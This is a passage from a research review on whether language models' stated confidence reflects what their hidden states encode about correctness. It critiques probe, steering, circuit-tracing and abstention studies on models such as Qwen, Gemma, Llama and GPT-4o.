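Another probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating, and explained 85 percent of the variation in that confidence. This is less surprising, because the rating prompt ends with "Confidence:" and the model writes the number next.

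Miao and Ungar then compared the weights of the accuracy probe, w_a, with those of the confidence probe, w_c, using cosine similarity:

cos(w_a, w_c) = (w_a · w_c) / (‖w_a‖ ‖w_c‖)

A similarity of 1 means the two directions are the same, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they are opposite. The similarity was below 0.04 at every layer. The researchers conclude that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it will state, and that it does not use the accuracy signal when it reports its confidence.

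### What perpendicular directions show

The weights of the accuracy and confidence probes are not aligned, but this doesn't mean that the model has a special structure that keeps accuracy and confidence apart. Two random directions would give much the same result, because a hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, and in a space of that size the cosine between random directions is within about 0.03 of zero 95 percent of the time.

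Perpendicular directions can also give closely related readings. Suppose one number in the hidden state rises with the length of a question and another with the rarity of its words. A probe that uses only the first number has weights (1, 0), and one that uses only the other has weights (0, 1). Their cosine is zero. But if long questions usually contain rare words, so that the two numbers have a correlation of 0.9, the probes' readings will also have a correlation of 0.9. In general,

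correlation of readings = w_aᵀΣw_c / √(w_aᵀΣw_a × w_cᵀΣw_c)

where Σ describes how the numbers in the hidden state vary together. This equals the cosine only if all the numbers vary independently and by the same amount, which is not true of real hidden states.

Miao and Ungar address part of this problem in an appendix by looking for ten directions each for accuracy and confidence, instead of one. The angles between the two sets were close to those between random sets. In most layers, the strongest correlation between any combination of accuracy readings and any combination of confidence readings was between 0.23 and 0.36, with a maximum of 0.40 across layers. Removing the confidence directions from the hidden states reduced the variation explained by the accuracy probe by 4 to 28 percent.

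These tests are more informative than the cosine, and they suggest that the two properties are related, but only weakly. However, the accuracy directions explained at most about a third of the variation in accuracy in this analysis, compared with 55 percent in the main one. If the appendix analysis captured only part of the accuracy signal, it may have missed part of the relation between that signal and stated confidence.

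The main comparison also has a problem because its two probes used different prompts. The accuracy probe was trained on hidden states that followed a request for a solution, and the confidence probe on states that followed a request for a rating. The model may represent the same information differently after each request. The appendix uses matched hidden states, which should reduce this problem.

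A simpler and more direct test for lost information is to compare how strongly the probe's reading and the model's stated confidence each correlate with accuracy. If the correlations on the same questions were 0.80 for the probe and 0.30 for stated confidence, then stated confidence would leave out information that the probe can read, whatever the angle between the directions. Miao and Ungar don't report the correlation for stated confidence.

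### Answering and rating together

To compare the rating-only prompt with the joint one, Miao and Ungar computed directions differently. They subtracted the average hidden state for low-confidence cases from the average for high-confidence cases, and did the same for low and high accuracy. With the rating-only prompt, the cosine between the two directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21. With the joint prompt, it was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging one's chances of solving it.

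Such interference could help explain why Xu, Wen and colleagues got better calibrated estimates when they didn't ask for answers. But the joint prompt tells the model to rate its confidence first and solve the problem afterwards, and the hidden states again come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The change must therefore come from the prompt's wording or from some preparation to solve the problem, so the name of the effect is misleading.

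If the reversal also affected the output, we would expect the joint prompt to produce higher confidence on questions the model gets wrong, giving an AUROC below 0.5. Miao and Ungar give no AUROC for this prompt. Zhou and colleagues also asked for an answer and a rating together, but with the rating last. Their AUROC was about 0.56, which is poor but not reversed.

### Steering the report toward the probe

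Miao and Ungar also tested whether they could control stated confidence by changing the hidden states. They asked for a rating on each question under 11 instructions, from "extremely uncertain" to no added note. For each question, they took the average hidden state when the model stated more than 75 percent and subtracted the average when it stated less than 25. They averaged these differences over questions to get a steering vector v, and added a multiple of it while the model wrote its rating:

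h′ = h + αv

On mathematics, Llama's stated confidence averaged 45 percent without steering, 18 percent with α at −0.75 and 86 percent with α at 0.75. The effect was much smaller for Qwen on TruthfulQA, where the same range of α moved confidence from 53 to 64 percent. A vector from mathematics questions also worked on other subjects, and vectors from base models worked on their instruction-tuned versions.

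So the direction influences the model's confidence rating. But each difference compares two ratings of the same question, so the vector mostly captures the effect of telling the model to be cautious or confident. It may play no part when the model ordinarily rates one question higher than another. Some baselines are also inconsistent. Without steering, Llama's average confidence on MMLU is 48.5 percent in one table and 18.7 percent in another, and the paper does not explain the difference.

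The full correction combines this vector with the accuracy probe:

1. The probe estimates the model's accuracy on a question, and a mapping fitted on validation questions recalibrates the estimate.
2. The researchers measure the average stated confidence at each steering strength from −2 to 2 on the validation questions.
3. For each new question, they choose the strength that should produce the probe's estimate, and average the confidence the model states in 50 steered responses.

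For example, Llama's average confidence on mathematics was 37 percent with α at −0.25 and 29 percent with α at −0.50. If the probe estimated 33 percent for a question, the method would set α to about −0.4.

The results below are for mathematics, with ECE in percentage points. They appear to be for the base models, not the instruction-tuned versions that most people use.

| Model | Ordinary ECE | Steered ECE | Improvement |
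|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 times |

The paper claims a 4–7 fold improvement, which doesn't match these figures. More seriously, it doesn't compare the method with ordinary recalibration of the stated confidence on the same validation questions, so readers can't tell from the table how much the hidden states contributed.

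Steering also adds no information, because the steered model reports the probe's estimate, which the researchers could have shown to the user directly. The same procedure could make the model report an estimate from another model or from a table of question difficulty. The correction therefore shows that researchers can set the model's stated confidence from outside, but not that the model could have used the accuracy signal when it produced its original report. Studies of the circuits that compute stated confidence test that possibility more directly.

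### Scale and ranking in a forecasting model

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast events. The model reads news articles, answers a question such as where a court hearing will take place, and states a probability that its answer is right. The researchers work for Eternis, which developed the forecaster, and for Goodfire, whose AI agent platform ran the experiments with human feedback.

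The main test used ten forecasts for each of 302 questions. Forecasts with a stated probability of 0.93 were right 70 percent of the time, and those with 0.75 were right 44 percent. The researchers also tested two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, on nearly the same questions with improved articles.

| Model | Probe ECE | Stated ECE | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
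| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence but no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. Its advantage was its probability scale, which it learned from thousands of forecasts marked right or wrong. Someone with the same marks could correct the stated confidence without looking at the hidden states, for example by replacing 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". This is fair if they mean that the model states its confidence on the wrong scale, but their main test provides no evidence that the stated confidence left out information about which forecasts were right.

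The GLM results support the communication explanation better, since the probes' AUROC was about 0.1 higher than that of stated confidence. The probes might have gained part of this advantage by picking up draft answers or probabilities in the model's written reasoning. After the researchers removed those cases, the advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.069 to 0.149. For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, and the interval included zero. So at least GLM-4.5-Air seems to have had information that was missing from its stated probabilities. Eternis-Forecaster may have learned to report such information during its forecasting training, but the models read different articles, so the comparison can't show whether it did.

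In a mathematics test, Sarfati and colleagues used answers marked right or wrong to improve the model's stated confidence. The model was a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. The probe was best at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.929, against 0.865 for token probability, the best alternative. But the recalibrated stated confidence had a lower calibration error (ECE) than the probe, at 0.125 against 0.143. Ghosh and colleagues found the same pattern.

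The forecasting study also provides evidence that accuracy and stated confidence are not completely separate. The study removed real news articles or added misleading ones, then measured how the probe's reading and the stated probability changed. Both moved in the same direction in 84 percent of cases, and the sizes of the changes had a rank correlation of 0.57. This suggests that the two signals share a good deal of information in this model.

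### Whether the probe reads question difficulty

A probe on Eternis-Forecaster's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned or answered, identified wrong forecasts with an AUROC of about 0.76. All ten forecasts for a question have the same hidden state at that point, so the probe could not distinguish between them, only between questions. The main probe, which also used the reasoning, did about equally well. Nearly all of its ability to identify wrong forecasts could therefore come from differences between questions.

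One such difference is whether the articles in the prompt mention the correct answer. Eternis-Forecaster was right 86 to 94 percent of the time when they did and 26 to 33 percent when they did not. If a tenth of the prompts contained the answer, and the model were right on 90 percent of those and 30 percent of the rest, a probe that detected only this difference would have an AUROC of about 0.62. Another model that read the same articles might detect the difference just as well.

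The mathematics test has a similar weakness. It combined problems from two American competitions, AMC and the generally harder AIME, so a probe could raise its AUROC by detecting which competition a problem came from.

Stated confidence also seems to depend mainly on the question. Sarfati and colleagues asked a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster to answer with and without reasoning. Its average confidence on each question was nearly the same both times (rank correlation 0.90). If both signals mostly track difficulty, that could explain why they have the same AUROC in the smaller forecaster.

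A better test would be whether the probe can separate right and wrong attempts at the same question, which would rule out question difficulty as an explanation. Researchers can also train a probe on another model's hidden states and see whether it predicts the first model's errors equally well. Even a probe that passes both tests may miss errors that the model produces in the same way as correct recall.

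Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the correct answer itself in hidden states, using a stricter control. They tested models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions and tried to decode the first token of the correct answer from the middle layers. The token counted as readable only if it scored higher than up to eight answers to other questions of the same kind. On a question about someone's birthplace, for example, it had to outscore other places. This control makes it harder for decoding to succeed by detecting only the type of question.

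In a substantial share of the models' failures, the correct token was readable but the model chose another one. Ruscio and Thompson describe this as a result about particular decoding methods, not about what the model knows. For most models, raising the correct token's support to the level typical of successful answers made it the first choice in more than half of the failures. But most of the full answers were still wrong, so a readable first token does not mean the model had the whole answer available.

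Such readings can easily go wrong. An earlier version of their paper normalized the final hidden state twice by mistake, which distorted several results and one of the conclusions. The tokens decoded from that state matched the model's own top choice only 16 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 96 to 100 percent after the correction.

### A frozen probe in conversation

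A probe trained on first answers may not measure the same thing later in a conversation. To test this, Tran fitted a probe to a model's first answers and left the probe's weights unchanged. In the next message, the user asked again, agreed with the answer, suggested a wrong answer or supplied the right one.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading rose by an average of 0.38 when the user asked again and the model kept a wrong answer. It rose by 0.64 when the model replaced a wrong answer with the user's right one, and fell by 0.35 when the user talked the model out of a right answer. The reading therefore corresponded more closely to whether the model kept or adopted an answer than to whether the answer was true. The rise for repeated errors was 0.32 on held-out questions, and it also occurred when the model repeated its answer word for word.

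The table gives the AUROC of four signals on Qwen2.5-7B, with the probe scored on held-out questions.

| Signal | First answer | After the user suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Token probability | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |

On first answers, the probe identified errors much better than stated confidence did, as the communication explanation predicts. But token probability and P(True) did equally well, so the hidden states provided no more information about errors than these simpler signals. After the misleading message, the probe lost most of its advantage over guessing, while P(True) did not.

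The drift may be specific to certain models. It held on unseen questions for Qwen2.5-7B and, after Tran corrected a problem with repeated text, for Llama-3-8B, but not consistently for Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B or Phi-4. The analysis was also exploratory, since one of the two hypotheses Tran had registered in advance failed and the other was inconclusive. The held-out probe ranked first answers reasonably well on all six models, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.85, so good performance on first answers doesn't show how a probe will behave once the user has replied.

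## Intervening on the computation of stated confidence

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information about correctness, but not that the model uses this information when it states its confidence. To test that, researchers change the hidden state while the model runs and check whether the stated confidence changes. Steering, as Miao and Ungar used it, is the simplest version. Other interventions allow more specific tests:

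- Patching copies a hidden state from a normal run into a run with damaged input, to see whether this restores the original output.
- Ablation replaces a hidden state, or the output of one component, with an uninformative average, to see whether the output changes.
- Swapping inserts a hidden state from a different question, to see whether the output moves toward the one for that question.
- Attention blocking stops one token from reading another. (Attention is the mechanism through which the computation at one token draws on earlier tokens.)

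### When the model computes its confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model computes its confidence when the prompt requests it, or computes it earlier and stores it. The main model they tested was Gemma 3 27B, which their employer, Google DeepMind, develops.

Gemma first answered a set of trivia questions. A new prompt then contained each question and Gemma's answer, followed by a line break and an instruction to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and Gemma wrote the class next.

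The experiments focus on two tokens, the line break after the answer and the final colon. A language model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at the line break cannot depend on the instruction that follows. If the information stored there affects the rating, the model must have started evaluating the answer before it processed that instruction.

The researchers first tested this with steering. They took 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", and subtracted the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first. All 50 answers were right, so the difference reflects confidence rather than correctness. Adding this direction at the line break raised Gemma's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the strongest effect at layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the final colon, the effect was strongest at layers 30 to 35.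 Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break or at the colon just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word.

This order suggests that Gemma stores an evaluation after the answer and retrieves it later to write the rating. But the prompt began by introducing an answer the model had given before, which may signal that an evaluation will follow. The experiment therefore doesn't quite show that Gemma evaluates every answer it gives in ordinary use.

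### Restoring, swapping and blocking

For the patching test, Kumaran and colleagues used only answers that Gemma had rated highly. They replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and Gemma's rating fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden state at a single token and layer, and measured

recovery = (patched − damaged) / (original − damaged)

Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3 percent of the lost confidence. If the original rating were 0.85 and the damaged one 0.05, the patched rating would be about 0.24. Restoring the next token recovered nothing (−1.4 percent). Ablating the information at the line break also disrupted the ratings only partly.

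A hidden state at the line break might store the answer rather than an evaluation of it. To check this, the researchers swapped hidden states between questions. A state from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the low-confidence answer's rating. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had much less effect, so inserting a state from another question doesn't by itself explain the result. But the low-confidence answers probably belonged to harder questions, and the swap may have transferred information about the question's difficulty instead of a judgment about the answer.

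Attention blocking shows how the information travels. The table gives the share of ratings that changed when the researchers blocked each connection. The short prompt asked for a number from 0 to 9 and had few tokens between the line break and the final colon.

| Prompt | Blocked connection | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Final colon to question and answer | About 10% (same as a control) |
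| Short | Final colon to line break | About 21% |
| Short | Line break to answer | About 20% |
| Full | All later tokens to line break | 20% |
| Full | All later tokens to last answer token | 50% |
| Full | The same, except that the line break can still read it | 20% |

The model evidently doesn't work out its rating at the final colon by attending back to the question and answer. In the full prompt, letting only the line break attend to the last answer token prevented more than half of the disruption, so the line break can relay much of the information. But four fifths of the ratings survived when no later token could attend to the line break. Kumaran and colleagues call stored confidence the dominant pathway but accept that others may contribute, and on these figures that contribution may be substantial.

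They also argue that none of the interventions pushed the hidden states outside their normal range, but their table shows that the stronger steering did so slightly. The better argument is that equally large changes at the neighboring token did not affect the ratings.

### What the stored confidence contains

If stated confidence were only a readout of token probability, the probabilities of the answer's tokens should predict it well. Kumaran and colleagues found that six summaries of those probabilities, including their average and minimum, together explained 10 percent of the variation in Gemma's ratings. Adding the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38 percent. The 38 percent figure comes from layer 40, well after the layers where changing this token had the most effect.

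The researchers conclude that the stored confidence is a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The stored confidence is clearly different from token probability, but the results don't show that it is better. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, while the average token probability had 0.75. The extra 38 percent is variation in the model's stated confidence, and some of it may be bias or a reaction to the prompt's wording. Gemma's ratings of the same answers under two arrangements of the prompt correlated at only 0.63.

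Even so, this is some of the strongest evidence against the view that a stated confidence is only an imitation of how people talk. Something the model computes about the answer feeds into the rating. Of the four claims in the communication explanation, the experiments support use. They provide much less evidence about loss, because they mostly trace information that did reach the report.

The main experiments also tested the method under favorable conditions, since the answers were a few words long, the model wrote no reasoning, and Gemma was already fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.12. The researchers found similar effects at the line break in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Patching and swapping also worked in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, but ablating the line break had no effect, probably because the written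 reasoning contained the same information.

### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the source of inflated confidence in worse-calibrated models. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, both trained to follow instructions, using questions from MMLU and two sets of open factual questions, PopQA and NQOpen. Each model answered a question and then stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 99.

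Their method works as follows:

1. Take a question that the model answered wrongly, and make a second prompt that is identical except that the right answer replaces the model's own.
2. For both prompts, measure how strongly the model favors high numbers over low ones. The measure is the average score (before conversion to probabilities) of six values from 70 to 99, minus the average score of six values from 0 to 30.
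3. Keep only the cases where inserting the right answer sharply lowers this measure.
4. Estimate how much each connection between components contributes to the difference, and add up the estimates for each component.

The components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process the hidden state at each token separately. Most of the influential components were in the middle and late layers. Eight components ranked in Qwen's top ten on all three question sets, and seven did so in Llama's. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than half a million, eliminated 74 to 79 percent of the models' preference for high numbers.

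Step 4 uses an approximation because testing every connection directly would take too long. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that the simplest form of this approximation can misjudge a component badly, since it assumes that the rest of the network responds linearly. Zhao and colleagues used a more careful form, then tested the top ten components by altering them directly. In these tests, several early blocks in Llama's top ten had no effect of their own. However, the tests changed each component only at the final token, so they could not show what it does at earlier tokens, such as those of the answer.

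The researchers next altered all ten components together and measured calibration on every question, including those the model answered correctly. In one version, they replaced each component's output with its average output on the prompts containing right answers. In the other, they subtracted a multiple α of the average difference between the two kinds of prompt. With the best α for each case, ECE on PopQA fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. On MMLU it fell less, from 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen and from 0.171 to 0.074 for Llama.

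### Better calibration without more information

These gains show that the components influence stated confidence, but not that the altered models give users better information about which answers are wrong. Both models were very overconfident, so anything that lowered their stated confidence by about the right amount would reduce ECE, as replacing every 95 with 60 did in the earlier worked example.

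Zhao and colleagues compared steering with Platt scaling, which recalibrates each stated confidence with a formula that has two fitted constants. Platt scaling uses no hidden states and does not improve discrimination, but it had a lower ECE than the best steering in all four cases they tested.

| Model and questions | Original ECE | Best steering | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
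| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

(The comparison is slightly uneven, because Platt scaling was fitted on half of the answers and tested on the other half, while the steering figures cover all of them.)

The researchers say they don't aim to beat ordinary recalibration, and they present the drop in ECE as further causal evidence for the circuit. That is reasonable, but a lower ECE doesn't show what happened to discrimination.

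Raising the intervention strength α from 0.5 to 0.6 for Llama on PopQA lowered ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Accuracy did not change, because the intervention came after the model had answered. The most likely explanation is that the stronger intervention made the stated confidence better calibrated on average but less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, Qwen's best Brier score after steering was 0.263, worse than the 0.25 it would get by stating 50 percent for every answer.

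### Whether these components ignore correctness

Zhao and colleagues call the components they found a "correctness-insensitive confidence-writing core" for three main reasons. The same components appear on different question sets. When the researchers substituted other answers, the components responded to whichever answer the model appeared to have given, largely regardless of whether it was right. And in Qwen on PopQA, only about three of the top ten components are also among the top ten that retrieve facts.

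The substitution test is the most relevant of these. The overlap between question sets is weaker evidence, because even a model with perfect self-knowledge would need some components to turn its estimate into a number, probably the same ones for every subject. Kumaran and colleagues would also predict the difference from fact retrieval, because they found that confidence depends on an evaluation made after the answer and that steering at the point where the model chooses its answer had no effect.

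The selection of cases also matters, because step 3 keeps only questions where the model is more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one. Components that explain this difference are unlikely to be good at recognizing right answers. The researchers ran the same search on the opposite cases, where inserting the right answer raised confidence, and found different components, mostly attention heads, that included none of the original top ten. They take this as a sign that the first circuit is specific to overconfidence. It also suggests that other parts of the model respond to correctness, at least on some questions.

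So the label may be accurate for the components but not for the model's confidence as a whole. Zhao and colleagues similarly describe the circuit as only part of the system that estimates confidence.

### Certainty as a default

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested Qwen3-4B on 450 short logic puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out two boxes, the pencil's location is certain, but if it rules out only one, the pencil could be in either of the others.

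The model could express doubt by using a word such as "might", answering "I don't know", or giving a score below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. On the uncertain puzzles, it wrongly expressed certainty 14 percent of the time when it used words, 27 percent when it could abstain, and 80 percent when it gave scores.

Mazzaccara and colleagues then used a transcoder, a separate network that breaks a layer's computation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found 20 features that were more active in uncertain puzzles and pushed the model toward words like "might". Suppressing these features reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99 percent to zero, while suppressing the top 20 features for certainty changed nothing. They conclude that the model expresses certainty by default, and expresses doubt only when a small group of features overrides this default.

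Tripling the activity of the uncertainty features had very different effects on the three kinds of response. For responses in words, it corrected about 94 percent of 34 errors, and it changed 30 of 82 wrong commitments to "I don't know". But it lowered only one of 241 wrong scores below 5. In those cases, the model had assigned an average probability of 95 percent to the score of 5.

This fits the idea that the stage that writes the number outputs high values almost regardless of its input. The scoring prompt may exaggerate the problem, though. It asks how confident the model is about "the answer to the yes/no question" without having the model answer first, and a model could reasonably be certain that the answer is "cannot tell". In the main tests, the researchers also boosted the features only in cases they had already identified as errors, so the results don't show whether the same change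 would make the model doubt things it should be sure of. Uncertainty about a puzzle with missing information also differs from uncertainty about whether one has remembered a fact correctly.

### A partial signal with an added bias

The findings of Kumaran and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues are compatible. A model could evaluate its answer, store the result, and then pass it through a late stage that pushes the number up. Suppose that e is the stored evaluation, from 0 to 1, and the late stage produces

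stated confidence = 90 + 10e

Answers with evaluations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 would then get 99, 96 and 94 percent. These numbers are far too high, but they preserve the order, so recalibration could fix them. If the model also rounds to the nearest multiple of five, it states 100, 95 and 95, and the second and third answers become indistinguishable. A bias therefore loses information only when combined with something else, such as rounding or a limit at the top of the scale.

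The locations also fit this account. In Gemma, the stored evaluation has the most effect in the first half of the network, at the token after the answer. The components in Qwen2.5-3B are mostly in the last third of its layers and act at the final token.

In a follow-up from the first group, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct. It answered yes for 98 percent of the right answers and 68 percent of the wrong ones. The model could therefore detect some of its errors, but it was biased toward accepting its own answers. After the researchers damaged the answer's tokens, restoring the hidden state at the line break recovered about 74 percent of this ability to detect errors.

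When the researchers supplied plausible wrong answers instead, Gemma accepted far fewer (about 31 percent, calculated from their figures). Part of the difference may come from a bias toward its own answers, like the one Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. But a model's own errors are the wrong answers most convincing to it, so they should be harder to reject even without such a bias.

The follow-up also describes stated confidence as a "lossy readout" of the stored signal, because a probe at the line break predicted Gemma's yes-or-no verdicts better than its stated confidence did. This is weaker evidence of loss than it sounds, since the probe was predicting the model's verdict and not whether the answer was right. A more relevant test used 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed when given a second try. Stated confidence was barely better than chance at predicting which new answers would be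 right (AUROC 0.524), and the probe did somewhat better (0.614). So the hidden state contained a little information that the stated confidence left out.

The source of the upward bias is less clear. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were worse calibrated than base models by all three of their confidence measures, and Zhao and colleagues also suspect that the bias comes from later training. Comparing the components in a base model with those in its instruction-tuned version would test this.

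Both groups have tested the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Its ECE was 0.06 when Kumaran and colleagues asked for a confidence category on trivia questions, and 0.647 when Zhao and colleagues asked for a confidence number on PopQA. The same model can therefore look well calibrated or extremely overconfident, depending on the questions and the format. Each group found its own mechanism in this model, so it would be a good model for testing the two mechanisms together.

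The experiment would use one set of questions and one prompt. Researchers would swap the hidden state after the answer between high- and low-confidence cases, first with the late components intact and then with their upward effect on stated confidence removed. If the swap changed the stated number about equally in both conditions, the late components would be adding a bias to a signal that already affects the number. If the swap had a much larger effect with the upward effect removed, the late components would be masking the signal. If it had little effect in either condition, the model would have little stored evaluation of its answers to report on these questions.

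The researchers would also need to measure AUROC before and after removing the push, because a fall in ECE alone would not show that the original numbers had left anything out. Swapping between right and wrong answers to the same question would then show whether the stored signal reflects whether the answer is correct or only the question's difficulty.

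## Whether models act on uncertainty they do not report

A person who can't put a number on their doubts may still act on them, for example by skipping a hard exam question. A language model could do the same. If it stated high confidence on every question but declined to answer the ones it would get wrong, it would be using information missing from its stated confidence, as the communication explanation predicts.

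The most detailed test comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, all released in 2024 or 2025, 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each. The experiment had four phases:

1. The model chose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the token probability of its choice, recalibrated it with temperature scaling, and asked separately for a stated confidence in one of ten categories.
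2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to decline.
3. The researchers steered Gemma's hidden states toward higher or lower confidence and counted how often it declined.
4. The prompt set a confidence threshold and told the model to decline whenever it fell below it.

Because the confidence measurements come from the first phase, the option of declining could not have influenced them.

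### Free abstention and the implied threshold

In the second phase, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". In fact every question had one. The researchers then modeled the choice to decline as

Pr(decline) = σ(β₀ + β_C × C + β_D × D)

Here σ converts any number to a probability, C is the recalibrated token probability from the first phase, and D measures how easy the question is, as the share of 20 GPT-4o attempts that got it right. The three β values are fitted. The implied threshold is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or decline. Since σ gives one half when its input is zero, the threshold is

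C* = −(β₀ + β_D × D) / β_C

DeepSeek tended to answer when its confidence was above 74 percent and decline when it was below, although the shift between the two was gradual. This threshold follows from a β₀ of 4.364, a β_C of −5.461, a β_D of −0.481 and an average D of 0.65.

| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Questions declined | Accuracy on the rest | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
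| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

(The fourth column follows from the published shares of right and wrong answers. For Gemma and Qwen, the paper's own text gives 60.5 and 73.1 percent, which don't match those shares. GPT-4o's threshold is also uncertain, because the coefficients published for confidence alone would put it at 56 percent.)

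All four models declined more often when their token probability was low. For GPT-4o, a 10-point increase in confidence cut the chance of declining by about 12 points. That was roughly ten times the effect of question difficulty, of how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, or of any single feature of the question's meaning. But confidence alone left most of the variation in GPT-4o's choices unexplained (a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 1 would be perfect prediction).

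The models were also not very good at choosing which questions to decline. Declining raised accuracy by only 2 to 9 percentage points. If GPT-4o did equally well in both phases on the questions it chose to answer, it would have got about 60 percent of the declined questions right. On the same assumption, the choice to answer, treated as a crude confidence score, has an AUROC of about 0.55 for GPT-4o and 0.53 to 0.57 across the four models, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for stated confidence. The comparison slightly favors stated confidence, because a ten-point rating carries more detail than a yes-or-no choice, but the choices show no sign that the models have a much better estimate than the one they state.

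Token probability did better than both stated confidence and the models' choices, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75. A rough calculation, assuming bell curves of equal width, suggests that GPT-4o could have reached about 80 percent accuracy, rather than 69 percent, if it had answered the same number of questions but picked those with the highest token probability. So GPT-4o's outputs contained information about its errors that neither its stated confidence nor its choices fully reflected.

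### Steering and instructed thresholds

To test for cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues built a steering vector from 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. For half of them, Gemma's best answer was much more probable than declining, and for the other half the margin was small. They applied the vector at different strengths while Gemma worked on 500 new questions. Without steering, Gemma declined about 28 percent of the time. It declined 66.5 percent of the time under the strongest steering toward low confidence and 7.0 percent under the strongest steering toward high confidence.

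This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose the 50 questions partly by how likely Gemma was to pick the fifth option, declining to answer. The vector may push Gemma toward or away from that option regardless of its confidence in the answer. The researchers attribute 67 percent of the effect to probability moving between the fifth option and the real answers. But Gemma always picked the most probable option, so measuring that movement is nearly the same as measuring its choice.

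The fourth phase avoids this problem. The prompt told the model to judge its confidence silently and answer only if it was above a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100 percent. All four models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose and, at any given threshold, when their first-phase confidence was low. Their decisions therefore depended on both the threshold and some internal signal.

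The models did not combine their confidence with the threshold very accurately. A model with 80 percent confidence should start declining to answer when the threshold passes 80. The fitted formulas put the switch at about 46 for GPT-4o, 54 for Gemma, 67 for Qwen and 76 for DeepSeek. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about one percentage point for every ten points of threshold. The original instruction had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

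### Acting on a poor signal

Stated confidence also predicted which questions the models would decline after the researchers controlled for token probability, difficulty and the other variables. This held for all four models in the second and fourth phases. In Gemma's free choices, stated confidence predicted declining better than token probability did, although stated confidence barely predicted whether Gemma's answers were correct (AUROC 0.533, where 0.5 is chance).

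Something that influences the model's stated confidence therefore also affects what it does, but is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. For example, a sense that the topic is familiar could raise the stated confidence and make the model more likely to answer without making the answer more accurate. The model would then be reporting its internal state fairly accurately, but that state would be a misleading sign of whether the answer is correct.

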